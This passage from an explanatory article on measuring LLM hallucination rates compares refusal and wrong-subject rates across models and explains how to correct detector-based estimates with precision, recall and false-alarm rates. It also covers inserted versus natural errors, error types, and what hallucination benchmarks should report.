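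| Model | Declined | Wrong subject, share of attempts | Wrong subject, share of all questions | Right subject, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 6.6% | 44.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 38.8% |

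GPT-5 mini has the lowest rate of all 25 models, just below GPT-5's. But GPT-5 wrote about the right subject almost twice as often, which the rate alone doesn't show. Refusals also lowered Llama 3.1 405B's error rate on HalluLens.

Declining to answer can also prevent many fabrications. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognized the subject equally often, but Llama declined many of the questions on which Gemma would probably have made something up. Declining helped GPT-oss-20B less. It declined more often than any other model and was still wrong about the subject in half of its attempts.

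These figures don't show how many refusals were justified. To find out, researchers could repeat the declined questions with an instruction to answer anyway. If a model then got most of them right, it had been too cautious.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark counts refusals. KGHaluBench gives a refusal one of three possible points because Robertson and colleagues want to reward models for admitting ignorance. A model that refused every question would score about 33% before an adjustment for difficulty, and six of the 25 models scored lower. Robertson and colleagues would prefer refusals that direct the user to a reliable source, which would justify part of the credit.

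### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

People can't check millions of words by hand, so researchers often have a detector count the hallucinations. Any detector misses some errors and flags some correct text, and these mistakes distort the rate. A study of 30 languages by ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, tries to correct for them. They put 51,133 questions to 11 small open models, ran a detector that flags individual tokens, and adjusted the result:

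estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Multiplying the flagged share of text by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the errors the detector missed. The corrected share can be higher or lower than the flagged share. The table uses the precision and recall measured against human labels and assumes that the detector flags 10% of the text in both languages.

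| Language | Precision | Recall | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 58.2% | 74.1% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 74.0% | 53.4% | 13.9% |

Without the correction, the two languages would look the same. The German detector raises too many false alarms, while the Arabic one misses almost half the errors.

Only five of the 30 languages had human labels. For the other 25, ul Islam and colleagues used texts into which GPT-4 had inserted errors and treated GPT-4's record of those errors as the correct labels. They justify this with a strong correlation (0.83) between the two kinds of estimate in the five languages that had both. But individual estimates differed considerably between the two. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated hallucination rate was 11.5% in German and 9.2% in Arabic with GPT-4's labels, but 8.7% and 10.2% with human labels, which reverses the order of the two languages. The estimates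 also varied by several points between runs, so neither order is certain.

The formula has a more basic weakness, because precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, of which 200 are wrong. A detector flags 160 of the wrong words and 40 of the 800 correct ones, so its precision and recall are both 80%. The same detector is then run on 1,000 words of ordinary text, of which 40 are wrong. It still flags 80% of the wrong words (32) and 5% of the correct ones (48), for a total of 80. Because the precision and recall from the test are equal, they cancel out in the formula, and the corrected rate is 8%, twice the true rate of 4%.

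A different correction avoids this by using the false-alarm rate, the share of correct words that the detector flags:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The problem probably affects the multilingual study. Annotators marked 5,777 errors in about 1,500 test passages, an average of nearly four each, although the passages started out as answers of only three to five sentences. Ordinary answers are unlikely to contain so many errors, so the published averages, between 7% and 12% of tokens depending on the model, may be too high. The paper doesn't give enough detail to work out by how much.

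### Inserted errors and natural ones

Even the better formula works only if the detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate on ordinary answers as on the test. Belikova and Rykov warn that deliberately inserted errors can carry traces of how they were made, so these rates may differ if the test uses such errors.

The multilingual study has some evidence for this. Across the five languages with human labels, the detector's F1 on the same texts averaged 83 when scored against GPT-4's labels and 65 when scored against human labels. GPT-4 also helped create the errors in the detector's training data, so the detector probably learned to recognize GPT-4's style of error. The annotators thought that 47% of the errors they marked were unlikely to fool a reader and 41% were likely to. Natural hallucinations are often convincing, so they are probably harder to detect.

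HAD-14B and InFi-Checker were also trained on inserted errors and did much worse on natural errors, but the texts and annotators differed between the two tests. A better-controlled test would use answers from one model, leave the natural errors in half of them, insert similar errors into correct answers from the other half, and have the same people label everything.

Part of the difference may come from the mix of errors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented things but only 50% of wrong names and dates. On a synthetic test with equal numbers of both, it catches 70% of the errors. If a model in ordinary use gets four names or dates wrong for every thing it invents, the detector catches only 58%. Researchers can correct for the mix if they know how common each type is, but this correction doesn't account for inserted errors that are easier to spot than natural errors of the same type.

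Some benchmarks take an intermediate approach that Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural. The model makes the errors itself, but researchers choose conditions that provoke them. PsiloQA, for example, withholds the text a model needs to answer, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user questions that are likely to cause errors. These errors are better than inserted ones for testing detectors. However, the error rates describe those conditions, so they can't serve as estimates for ordinary use.

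### What types add to a single rate

Suppose two assistants answer questions from a company's documents, and 10 of every 100 answers from each one fail. In the first, 8 of the failures contradict the documents and 2 add something that isn't there. In the second, 2 contradict the documents and 8 add something. The failure rates are the same, but the assistants need different fixes. A stricter instruction to use only the documents might help the second assistant. The first was already using the documents but misread them, so it probably needs a better model or clearer documents.

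Users can also weight each type of error by the harm it does. If a contradiction does this company five times as much harm as an addition, the first assistant's failures add up to 42 units of harm and the second's to 18. Another company could choose different weights and find the first assistant less harmful, much as the ranking of models on FaithBench changed depending on which errors counted.

A total can also hide a change in the kind of error. In KGHaluBench, the five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters wrote about the wrong subject in 55% of their attempts on average, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. The rate of wrong details fell less steeply, from about 52% to 27%. The larger models usually write about the right subject, so their remaining errors are mostly wrong details in otherwise sound answers, and readers are less likely to notice these. The split is approximate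 because the subject check agreed with human judgement 79% of the time and the software counts missing details as wrong.

Most of GPT-5.2's gain from web search on HalluHard's research questions came from fewer nonexistent references. A developer who saw only the model's total for those questions might conclude that web search had made it better at reading papers.

All of these uses depend on sufficiently accurate labels. The detector in the multilingual study reached an F1 of only 30 to 52 against human labels when it also had to name the type of hallucination, and ul Islam and colleagues did not publish rates by type. If they had, an apparent shift from one type to another could have come from the detector confusing the two.

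It is not yet known whether sorting errors by type leads to better decisions. Mishra, Niu, Bao, Wu and their colleagues all give practical reasons for their categories, but their published results don't compare people who saw the types with people who saw only a total. PRISM comes closest because it measured how common remedies change each type of error, but those remedies weren't chosen on the basis of error type. Bai and colleagues found that detailed labels helped in training a detector, which is a separate benefit from helping people make decisions.

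An experiment could settle the question fairly directly. Three groups of developers would receive the same faulty system and choose one repair. One group would see the total error rate, another would see the rate for each type of error, and a third would see the total rate and read 20 failed answers. The researchers would then count the errors that remained on new questions. The third group matters because reading a few failures might be as useful as a full set of labels for error type and would take much less work.

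### What a benchmark should report

The most useful figures are the counts of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers. Readers can use them to calculate all three rates and to set a penalty for wrong answers that suits their own work. Readers who have only a rate and an index must reconstruct the counts, as for Opus 5.5 and Carbon above.

To interpret the counts, readers need to know the model's effort setting, the tools it could use, any fallback model, the prompt, and the version and date of the test. They also need to know whether the designers removed easy questions or selected hard cases, because results from such a test can't be used as an everyday error rate.

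If a detector or an LLM judge labelled the answers, the benchmark should report that labeller's recall and false-alarm rate on natural answers that people have also labelled. It should also include the judge's prompt, since the labels depend on it. For each error type, it should give the number of cases and how often annotators agreed on it.

Norman and colleagues argue that the questions and code should also be open, so that others can repeat the test, and that experts in the field should help from the start. Experts can cost several hundred dollars an hour, but many developers can share their questions, and the questions usually stay useful for longer than a model does. AA-Omniscience relies on a software agent and published sources rather than experts, which makes it easy to extend to new topics.

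Developers may train on a benchmark's public questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models in October 2026, the indexes on the two sets differed by 0.2 points on average, so there was little sign of such training. But private questions don't prevent every kind of gaming. Norman and colleagues recall a 2015 image recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. With that many attempts, the best score is partly luck, so benchmark publishers should also report how many versions of a model its developer submitted.
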